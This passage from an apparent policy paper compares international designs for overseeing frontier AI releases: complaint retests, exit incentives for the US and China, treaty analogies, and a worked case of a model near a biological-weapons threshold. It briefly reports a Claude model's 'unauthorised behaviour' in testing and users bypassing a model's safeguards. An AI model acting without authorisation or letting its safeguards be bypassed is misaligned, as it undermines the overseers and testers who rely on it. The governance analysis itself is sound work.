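Inspectors need the logs as well as the final score, for example to see how many attempts the model was given. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of breaking into a test system each time it tries. It will succeed at least once in ten attempts only about 26% of the time, but in 100 attempts about 95% of the time. A company could honestly report that its model had failed after ten attempts, even though an attacker who used it 100 times would probably get in.

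Inspectors should then repeat part of the test themselves, with more attempts and some new questions, because the logs may not show what the developer failed to try.

### Keeping commercial rivals out

A company might use the procedure to delay a competitor. It could not complain directly, but it could either persuade a friendly government to complain or fund an organisation that did. Complainants should therefore have to disclose who helped and who funds them. Few others know as much about testing models as rival companies do, so rivals may well have useful evidence and should be free to send it to the technical office under their own names.

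Fines would not be much of a deterrent. If a two-week delay cost a developer $50 million in sales and a tenth of those went to one rival, the rival would gain $5 million, so it would willingly pay $1 million for the retest. The test-ban treaty has better penalties for states that make abusive requests. Its council can suspend their right to request inspections or to sit on the council, as well as charge them for the inspection. An AI council could do the same, and could bar an organisation that had hidden a company's backing.

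Frontier states could also misuse the procedure against each other. The United States could complain about every Chinese model, and China could do the same in return. A limit of one open complaint per state would help, as would a rule against complaining twice about the same model without new evidence.

The retesters need rules too, because they would see a developer's most valuable secrets. The World Bank does not let members of its Inspection Panel work for it afterwards. A lifetime ban on working for any AI company would probably deter the best evaluators, but a two-year ban seems reasonable.

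A state can make a mistaken complaint in good faith, so the council should penalize it only if a majority of frontier states and a majority of non-developing states find that it acted in bad faith. A levy on frontier companies could pay for other retests, so that Barbados would not have to risk part of its health budget to question a result.

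## Voice, veto and the risk that frontier states leave

A retest or a 14-day hold binds the United States only if it accepts the treaty behind the measure. A frontier state can refuse to join, leave later, or license its companies to act outside the rules, and all three count as exit. The more power states without frontier developers gain over American and Chinese models, the less reason the United States and China have to join or stay.

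### When a frontier state would stay

A frontier state has reason to stay in a regime as long as

B − C ≥ A

B is what membership is worth to a frontier state, C is what the state expects to lose from decisions that other members impose, and A is what it could get by acting alone. Membership might bring limits on its rivals and easier access to foreign markets. Acting alone might bring faster releases, and the state would still benefit from other countries' restraint.

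Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership is worth $40 billion a year to a frontier state and acting alone is worth $25 billion. The state will then accept constraints that cost it up to $15 billion a year. If the non-developing states can together veto any release, and the frontier state expects them to block four models a year at a cost of $5 billion each, it expects to lose $20 billion a year and will leave. If they can only delay a release by up to 28 days, four delays a year at $1 billion each will cost it $4 billion, so it will stay.

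| Right of the non-developing states | B | C | B − C | A | Frontier state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over releases | 40 | 20 | 20 | 25 | Leaves |
| Delay of up to 28 days | 40 | 4 | 36 | 25 | Stays |

If all four models were dangerous, the veto would formally be the stronger protection, but it would stop none of them because the frontier state would have left. If developers used the delays to fix the safeguards on even two of the four, the weaker right to delay would have done more good. A veto used only twice a year would cost $10 billion and the frontier state would stay, but the other members would have to convince it beforehand that they would use the veto so rarely.

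They would find this hard, because a government may worry less about the average veto than about the worst one. If it saw a 5% chance each year that a veto would cost it a technological lead worth $500 billion, that risk alone would add $25 billion to the expected cost. A delay with a fixed limit would worry it less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a 28-day delay would use up at most about an eighth of that lead.

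One exit can also cause another. If China valued membership mainly because it restrained American companies, an American exit might cut that value from $40 billion to $15 billion. Even with only the cheap delays, membership would then be worth a net $11 billion to China, which would probably leave too unless acting alone had also become much less attractive.

No government can calculate these figures, and leaders often leave treaties for domestic political reasons. Past cases are a better guide to how much constraint powerful states will accept.

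### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous atomic activities everywhere. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once the controls were working. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

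The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto in the Security Council because it expected to lose most votes at the UN, where American allies and friends were in the majority. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and keeping the veto unchanged. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

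The veto was only part of the problem. Soviet leaders also disliked the idea of foreign inspectors, distrusted a timetable that let the Americans keep their bombs during the transition, and were already trying to build their own. The plan might well have failed even if Baruch had left the veto question out, as some American officials wanted. But the case suggests that a state which expects to be in a permanent minority will see majority voting as a serious disadvantage. It also suggests that the state in second place may refuse any limit that would keep it there. This could apply to China if a threshold stopped its companies just short of the American frontier.

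### Rewriting the seabed rules

The original 1982 terms for seabed mining could have forced mining companies to sell their technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining enterprise. They also allowed the Authority to limit production, and would eventually have allowed three-quarters of the members to change the system for everyone. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By late 1993 the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force, but almost all were from developing countries, few of which could have paid for the Authority or mined the seabed themselves.

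The 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, and added the voting chambers that let a few industrial states block a decision. Germany joined that year, and Japan, France and Britain followed within three years. The United States signed the agreement, but its Senate has never approved the treaty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig attributes this partly to concerns about the mining provisions (*NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*). Developing countries therefore gave up much of their power over mining, and most industrial states joined, but the largest, the United States, did not.

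The United States now licenses mining in international waters under its own 1980 law. President Trump signed an order promoting the industry in April 2025, and NOAA, the American ocean agency, revised its application rules in January 2026, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* page. At the start of July 2026 the agency had issued no permit for commercial mining. It later certified an exploration application from the American arm of The Metals Company, and conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the required documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected decisions on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The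 Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

Another subsidiary of The Metals Company holds an exploration contract with the Authority, so the company can look for better terms both within the treaty and outside it. An AI developer could similarly use a subsidiary in a member state for sales and one in a non-member state for releases that the regime would delay. To prevent this, an AI treaty would need to treat a developer and its subsidiaries as one company.

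A state that acts outside a regime may still have legal duties. Customary international law binds states whether or not they join a treaty, and Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that it requires the United States to assess and prevent pollution from the mining it licenses. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of environmental assessment in its Uruguayan pulp mills judgment. A comparable argument could one day apply to a government that let a company release a model likely to harm other countries. But somebody has to enforce the duty, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

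The International Seabed Authority still reserves a council seat for the United States, more than thirty years after offering it. An AI treaty could set a deadline for such concessions, so that a special seat or blocking right would lapse if the state it was meant to attract had not joined within three years.

### Leaving the WHO and staying in the whaling commission

The United States left the World Health Organization even though WHO has little power to compel anyone. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations as a threat to American sovereignty, although WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding with or without the amendments.

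This casts some doubt on the idea that weaker rights will keep a frontier state in. Trump's order complained about WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American contributions, so the administration objected to much more than legal constraints. Its decision to leave also came six months before it used its right to reject the amendments, so nobody can say whether that right might have been enough to keep the US in. Argentina announced its own withdrawal about two weeks after Trump's order, which is consistent with the concern that one exit can encourage others.

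The whaling commission is a better test of a right to object, because two countries faced the same ban with different legal options. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Under its rules, a member that objects to a decision within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway and Japan objected. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member.

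Japan gave up its objection in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept catching whales under an exception for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice found that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

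The comparison suggests that a right to object can keep a dissatisfied member in an organization, where it continues to share data and other governments can question it. The evidence is limited, because it covers only two countries and Japan had wider grievances with the commission. Norway's objection also means that the ban doesn't bind it at all. The commission could tolerate this because many other countries had stopped whaling. If the United States exempted itself from an AI threshold, much of the world's frontier AI would be exempt.

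### Consensus as a veto in Antalya

The UN climate talks take substantive decisions by consensus, so no government is outvoted. *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (Sarfraz, 2026) reports that a draft rule from the 1990s would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil producers opposed it. Governments never settled the dispute.

In November 2026 the annual UN climate conference met in Antalya, Turkey. Germany, small island states and others wanted its main text, the Antalya Pact, to mention the transition away from fossil fuels. About 130 countries backed their proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026). Saudi Arabia insisted on removing the words, and the final draft omitted them. The European Union, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands then rejected that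 draft (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #6*, 2026). On 22 November the conference president announced that there was no agreement (Xinhua, *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*, 2026).

Governments disagree about who used the veto unreasonably. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union and report that more than 100 developing countries did not support the fossil fuel proposal. That figure is hard to reconcile with 130 supporters, and there was no vote to settle the matter. The conference did adopt many smaller decisions, including one on support for countries struck by climate disasters, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

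With its veto, the Marshall Islands helped to stop a text it considered worse than nothing, but it could not obtain the text it wanted. Barbados would be in the same position on an AI council that worked by consensus. It could block a loose threshold, but American and Chinese companies would then go on releasing models under their own rules.

Sarfraz also reports that Saudi Arabia, India, China and others defend consensus, arguing that majority voting would let one group of countries impose obligations on another and that governments are less likely to carry out decisions they formally opposed. The second argument is a milder version of the exit dilemma, because a state that ignores a decision has in practice left part of the regime. But consensus has not kept every country in the climate regime either. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, yet Finke notes that the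 United States has withdrawn, returned and given notice to withdraw again.

Consensus is also very hard to replace once a body has adopted it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed a voting rule, but the conference put it on hold on the opening day, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung report that governments also failed to agree on a separate item about decision-making and carried it over to the next session. The founders of an AI council should therefore settle its voting rule in the treaty, before any state joins.

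### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models when it launched in September 2026, but their governments describe international oversight quite differently.

The American government has campaigned against new institutions all year. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and offered partnerships instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that by September, Washington was planning to press the other G20 members before their December summit in Miami not to create AI oversight bodies. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" which needed careful management,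 but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

His administration does restrict models at home. It has reportedly asked companies to pause some work on encryption and pulled back several unreleased models. It therefore seems to object mainly to letting other countries decide, and a small change in voting rules is unlikely to overcome that objection.

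China sounds more open. President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Neither position commits China to accepting another country's finding about a Chinese model. A UN framework could also constrain China little, because China can veto binding decisions in the Security Council. As long as China is behind, a limit on frontier models would restrain American companies first.

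The American position could change. Finke mentions that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. By September, several American industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A treaty that binds everyone could benefit companies that would slow down if their rivals did, and these companies may be able to persuade a later administration.

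### Opt-outs and notice periods

An opt-out makes limits easier for states to accept. To keep opt-outs from making the regime ineffective, a treaty could require a state to object within 90 days of a threshold's adoption, before anyone knows which model will cross it. The objection could lapse after two years unless the state renewed it and gave reasons. It should cover only the threshold, so the objecting state would still have to notify others of dangerous models, report incidents and admit inspectors. Barbados would then still be warned about a dangerous model even if it lost the protection of the limit.

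A notice period makes a state wait before its withdrawal takes effect. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that caps training compute, and would allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events. Finke reasons that if a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to catch up and began building a data centre, members would have time to leave and stay ahead, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. By this measure, a frontier state could not safely wait any longer than that. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

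A four-month notice period would be long enough to stop a government from escaping a particular hold by withdrawing. If the United States gave notice on the day a council delayed an American model, the hold would reach its 28-day limit about three months before the withdrawal took effect. But a company could use the notice period to order chips and build data centres, so that it was ready to start a previously forbidden training run as soon as the country left.

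States also find ways around notice periods. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the decision one day before the three months were up. When it withdrew again in January 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. An AI treaty should require a full new notice period if a state takes back its notice and later decides to leave after all. Cooperation can end long before membership does. Within days of Trump's order to leave WHO, American health officials were told to stop working with the organization, although the United States remained a member for another year.

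Making exit harder is also risky because, Finke argues, a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. Secret violation could be worse for the other members than open withdrawal, because they would keep restraining their own companies without knowing that a rival had stopped.

### Rewards for members and conditions for starting

Members could also make acting alone less attractive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a commercial reason to join. Members of an AI regime could keep models from non-member states off their markets. In the invented example, if this cost the frontier state $7 billion a year, acting alone would be worth $18 billion instead of $25 billion. Staying under the veto would still be worth $20 billion, so the frontier state would stay.

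The effect of this remedy depends on which states take part. The European Union and India could make exclusion expensive, but a ban by Barbados would mostly harm its own people. Nigeria might refuse to give up useful American models for a treaty. The United States could also retaliate, and Trump has already threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The Netherlands could apply pressure by withholding the machines that advanced chipmakers rely on, but it would risk its relationship with its most powerful ally.

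Members should share safety warnings with non-members. If they discovered that a model could break into hospital software and did not tell the United States, American patients would be in danger, and infected systems there could spread the damage to members. Members could sensibly reserve votes, shared computing power and quick acceptance of each other's test results for themselves.

Another remedy is for the treaty to take effect only once named states have joined, so that no frontier state has to restrain itself before its rival does. The danger is that any named state can then block the treaty by staying out. The nuclear test-ban treaty requires every state on a fixed list to ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force.

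The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took the opposite approach. Any 50 countries could bring it into force by ratifying it, and it took effect in 2021. But Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it, so it doesn't directly limit any existing weapons.

An AI treaty could start in two stages. The duties to notify and to share test methods would begin once 30 states had joined. The power to delay releases would begin only when both the United States and China had ratified. China could join early without fearing that it alone would be subject to delays, and states without frontier developers could train inspectors in the meantime. Either frontier state could still postpone the second stage forever by not ratifying, so the treaty should let members vote after five years to start it without the missing state.

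### Could a regime keep everyone and still constrain anyone?

A sceptic can reply that this bargaining leads to a treaty not worth having. States without frontier developers could keep giving up powers until the United States had no reason to leave, but by then the treaty would not require any American company to change its plans. The Paris Agreement shows the risk. New national climate plans were due in February 2025, but Finke reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

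A weak regime could even do harm. A company could advertise that its model met the international threshold, and a government that wanted stricter rules might find them harder to defend. Several governments in Antalya evidently thought a bad text was worse than none. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, the lead negotiator for the Marshall Islands, said she would "sleep well" because she had not signed the text.

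Defenders of a modest start can point to the ozone regime. Governments agreed in 1985 on a convention with no binding cuts, added the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then tightened it repeatedly. Finke borrows part of this approach but argues that AI develops too fast for governments to begin with research alone, and would impose restrictions from the first day. Compliance with the ozone rules also became cheaper as industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals. An AI regime may lack this advantage, because the commercial value of a more capable model may keep rising.

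The inequality suggests that non-developing states can constrain a frontier state, but only up to the point where it would rather leave. In the invented example, they could impose constraints costing it up to $15 billion a year. It would leave if the constraints cost $20 billion, but a regime that imposed none would give up influence those states could have had. Nobody knows where the real limit lies, and the present American government may value membership so little that any constraint would make it leave.

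States without frontier developers have to make the same comparison. Before negotiating, they could agree on the least they would accept, perhaps early notice, access for their own experts and a short binding hold. If the frontier states offered less, they could refuse to sign and coordinate rules for their own markets. That alternative would be worth a lot to the European Union or a large group of countries acting together, but very little to Barbados alone.

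## One threshold decision run through each design

Suppose that on day 0 a company in California finishes testing a new model, and the results suggest that it gives novices enough help with biological weapons to cross an agreed threshold. The company plans to release the model on day 30. Its testers disagree about the result because novices in the trial grew a harmless virus as a stand-in, and some testers think a dangerous one would have been much harder to grow. The records that could settle the argument contain usable instructions, so nobody can publish them.

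The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in June places them below the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic also placed their successor below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". The company had changed the threshold in between, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so the two findings may use different definitions.

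### How quickly models arrive and improve

Thirty days is fairly generous by recent standards. Astra went from first warning to release in 27 days, and outside testers often get much less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists publicly documented cases, compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take too long. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, which in the invented case would end around day 28.

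The company's own staff may have been using the model for some time before day 0. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI paused staff access to a model after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A rule that applies only to releases would not cover internal use.

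Reviewers would also have many models to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Including ten Chinese developers, at least 42 flagship models appeared in the first 265 days of 2026, or about one every six days. A council that spent 30 days on each would average nearly five reviews at a time.

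The research group Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and between November 2025 and June 2026 a new model set the record every 23 to 56 days. At that rate, the frontier would advance by about one point by day 30, which is less than the margin of error on a leading model's score, and by about seven points by day 180, which is slightly more than the gap between the record holders of December 2025 and April 2026. The index doesn't measure biological danger, but these figures suggest that a decision would stay roughly as relevant after a month's delay but not after six months.

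By then the company would probably have replaced the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, version 5.1 twelve weeks later and version 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the same pace, the invented company would release successors around days 114 and 183.

Customers also switch to new models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models on Vercel, a platform for web developers, have a half-life of six weeks. If use halved every six weeks, a model released on day 30 would have about 8% of its initial use left on day 180. Web developers can switch models more easily than hospitals, so this is probably an extreme case. A late finding could still be useful, because an attacker needs only one account with access to the old model, and its successors may have the same dangerous ability.

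### What each design could do by day 180

For each design, we assume that the United States has accepted it, the institution already exists, and the company reports its result honestly on day 0. The table uses the designs as adapted to AI and keeps the original institutions' time limits unless a shorter one exists.

| Design | By day 1 | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every state has a short warning | Regional groups send questions | Washington has replied with reasons, and the release goes ahead | An inquiry commission could have reported, if it met its deadline |
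| Constituency board | The chair and vice-chair can act together | Seat holders are still consulting governments | The board could vote on a summary | The board could have clarified the definition |
| Group vote | No decision | Members have a proposal to change the threshold | The notice period is running | Members can hold their first vote, which would take effect six months later |
| Expert limit, equal votes | No decision | No decision | Experts are collecting evidence | The procedure is a tenth of the way to its five-year limit |
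| Delegation | The regulator can request documents | Its expert panel could vote for an alert | The regulator could have decided whether to act | A change to the threshold might have taken effect |
| Emergency declaration | Washington is assessing the report | The head of the technical office could have imposed a hold | A review panel has checked the hold | The hold has expired |
| Sealed joint test | Testers can submit questions they prepared earlier | An automated test is nearly complete | Experts have signed a report | The full evidence is still locked away |
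| Complaint | There may be no finding to contest | A retest could be starting | A retest could be complete | The dispute is over |

The group vote, the Codex procedure and an import rule with the Cartagena Protocol's 270-day limit are all far too slow to judge this model. But if governments had used these procedures two years earlier to settle how closely a practice virus must resemble a dangerous one, they could have prevented much of the testers' dispute. An answer that takes a year to settle could apply to dozens of later models.

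A constituency board could also help write the rules. But even if a seat holder got replies from 24 governments by day 30, those governments would be replying to a summary that omitted the most important evidence.

Delegation leaves less time to act than the table suggests. Even if the EU's experts voted instantly, the AI Office's two reviews could last until day 28, leaving the office two days to block the release. It might also have no legal ground for doing so, because a disputed test result doesn't show that a company has broken the law.

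The emergency hold also starts too early. If Washington used all the time allowed to assess and report the result, the head of the technical office could declare an emergency on day 3. A 14-day hold would then end on day 17, before the planned release on day 30. With one renewal it would end on day 31, delaying the release by only one day. The hold should therefore start on the planned release date and last until day 44, or day 58 if renewed. Limits on internal use and better security for the model's weights should still start on day 3. To stop companies from announcing a false early release date to use up the hold, the hold's 14 days should begin only once the company has given testers the final version.

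A sealed test could be quick if the testers had prepared everything beforehand, as SecureBio's eight days suggest. But it would probably leave part of the question open, because it might show that the model gives accurate instructions without showing whether a novice could follow them. A second human trial could easily run past day 30, since novices need much longer to grow a virus than the few days testers need to send a model thousands of questions. Governments would therefore need to have decided in advance what an inconclusive result means.

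The complaint procedure rewards a company for publishing early. Other states have seven days to complain, and resolving a complaint can take up to 19 more. If the company announced on day 4 that the model was below the threshold, even a complaint on day 11, the last day allowed, would be resolved by day 30. If it waited until day 23, a complaint on day 30 could delay the release until day 49.

### Comparing the designs

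These ratings are judgments about an AI version of each design. "Secrecy needed" means how much the design depends on people who see dangerous evidence keeping it secret.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy needed | Influence for non-developing states | Expertise needed | Exit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | High: a warning arrives within a day | Low: the notice omits test answers | Low: they can object but not decide | Medium: a good objection needs technical advice | Low: it causes little delay |
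| Constituency board | Medium: consultation takes weeks | Medium: seat holders may see more than their governments | Medium: many governments share a vote | Medium: each group needs advisers | High: one group could block a release |
| Group vote | Low: a change takes about a year | Low: members can debate wording in public | High: a change needs their group's majority | Medium: delegates must understand definitions | Medium: frontier states can also block changes |
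| Expert limit, equal votes | Low: it may take five years | Medium: experts see data, governments see summaries | High: they hold most votes | High: experts must assess each danger | High: frontier states can always lose |
| Delegation | Medium: one case takes about four weeks | Medium: the regulator's staff see evidence | Low: small states can rarely overrule the regulator | Medium: states can share specialists | Medium: companies may withhold models from its market |
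| Emergency declaration | High: a hold can start within days | High: advisers need raw results | Medium: they vote mainly on renewal | High: a few people must judge quickly | Medium: the delay has a limit |
| Sealed joint test | Medium: it takes one to four weeks | High: testers handle dangerous questions and answers | Medium: they help write and observe the test | High: few people can run one | Low: it need not restrict a release |
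| Complaint | Medium: it can add 19 days | High: retesters read the logs | Medium: any state can start one | High: retesters must find hidden errors | Medium: the delay has a limit |

Some of these ratings depend on details that governments could change. A sealed test would carry more exit risk if a bad result automatically stopped a release. Delegation would give small states more influence in a region where each had an equal vote, though few such regions could make a company comply. The rating for equal votes is high only because these states could outvote the frontier states on a rule, but they would still have no influence over a model that was released and replaced before the committee finished meeting.

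None of the designs rates high on both speed and influence. The obvious response is to use different designs at different stages.

### Broad votes with a small cleared panel

In one combination, all member states would vote on the rules, a small panel would judge each model, and a broader body would review the decision afterwards. The 30-member council from the earlier example would have adopted a definition by group majority by day 0. Seven experts with security clearances, three of them from non-developing states, would judge the disputed model. They would run a sealed test in the first two weeks, read the records of the human trial, and vote by day 25. If they found the model had crossed the threshold, or could not decide, the company could release it only with the stronger safeguards.

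This separates setting a standard from deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the United States for letting the director of the National Security Agency do both for advanced cyber capabilities. It recommends having federally funded research centres that don't depend on developers' money assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision. An international panel could follow the same principle, though the US government would find foreign experts much harder to accept than its own research centres.

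The combination could fail before the panel met. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous version and, only weeks earlier, reported unauthorised behaviour. If an allied government with one of the world's best testing teams can lose access, a panel with members from Kenya and Barbados should not rely on goodwill, and access would have to be a condition of release.

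A vague definition would cause a different failure. If the council had never decided what counts as a suitable practice virus, the seven experts would have to decide by day 25, making a policy judgment that was supposed to be the council's. They could send the question back, but the council might need months to answer.

The most serious failure comes at the review stage. Suppose the panel clears the model by four votes to three, with all three experts from states without frontier developers voting against. The company releases the model on day 30, and Barbados asks for a review. The US government let the seven experts read the trial records but refuses to show them to anyone else.

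The reviewers can still check whether the panel had enough time and followed the council's definition, and whether the developer limited its access, but not whether the panel's finding was right. Suppose that ten of every 100 models sent to the panel have crossed the threshold, and that the panel judges nine cases in ten correctly. It will correctly flag nine dangerous models and wrongly flag nine safe ones. It will also clear 82 models, one of which is dangerous. Reviewers who see only the findings would know that "crossed" is wrong half the time and "not crossed" is almost always right, but they could not tell which findings were wrong.

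A divided vote would give the reviewers a reason to worry but no way to resolve it. They might suspect the American expert of protecting an American company, and the US government might suspect the other experts of voting against the United States. Publishing the panel's arguments might help if they were about the choice of practice virus in general terms, but not if they depended on a particular step in the instructions.

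One remedy would be to treat any finding that reviewers cannot examine as inconclusive. The company would have to apply the stronger safeguards until Washington let a second security-cleared panel see the records, which would give Washington a reason to share them. But a complaint could then lead to restrictions on a model that the original panel had cleared, and Washington might leave the arrangement rather than accept that. Such restrictions would be much less common if the second panel could reopen a finding only when at least three of the original seven experts had dissented. However, unanimous mistakes would then go uncorrected, including any caused by a test that misled all seven experts.

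### Frontier states decide but must answer objections

The other combination would leave decisions to the frontier states, which would have to notify everyone else and answer their objections. On day 1, Washington would send the warning. Other governments would have until day 7 to object, and Washington would have to reply with reasons by day 21. It could then delay the release, require safeguards or do nothing.

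A frontier state can move quickly enough. In June 2026, reports that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards led the US Commerce Department to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals within 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order came three days after the model's release, and access returned 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

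Those decisions also show how little a duty to answer might accomplish. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including some still on sale, could find the same software flaws that had prompted the order. This was a developer's claim about its own product, but an independent tester could have checked it within days. Other governments had no formal right to ask for such a check, even though the order applied specifically to their citizens. If they had had a right to object, Washington might have met its duty by replying that the evidence was classified, which would have given them nothing to assess.

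The current American rules might not cover the invented model. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and doesn't mention biological ones. The White House also planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its reviews, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A developer could therefore publish such a model for download without any review, and publication can't be reversed.

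A duty to notify could also conflict with national secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration still had not published its testing framework in October, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access to frontier models as moving from open politics into national security, where governments usually give fewer reasons for their actions.

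The duty to answer would be stronger if Washington also had to publish each objection next to its reply, state which parts it had withheld, and let a cleared foreign expert check whether the secret evidence existed and supported the decision. The expert could not change the decision. But if Washington allowed the release on day 30 despite the expert's disagreement, Barbados could at least warn its hospitals and consider keeping the model out of public services.

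Frontier states are less likely to leave under this combination, because they keep the final decision. Other countries may leave instead. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that unpredictable American pauses may push governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. A government that received no useful answer from Washington about the disputed model might reasonably switch to them too. Its objections to the next American release would then carry less weight, because the company would have fewer customers there to lose.
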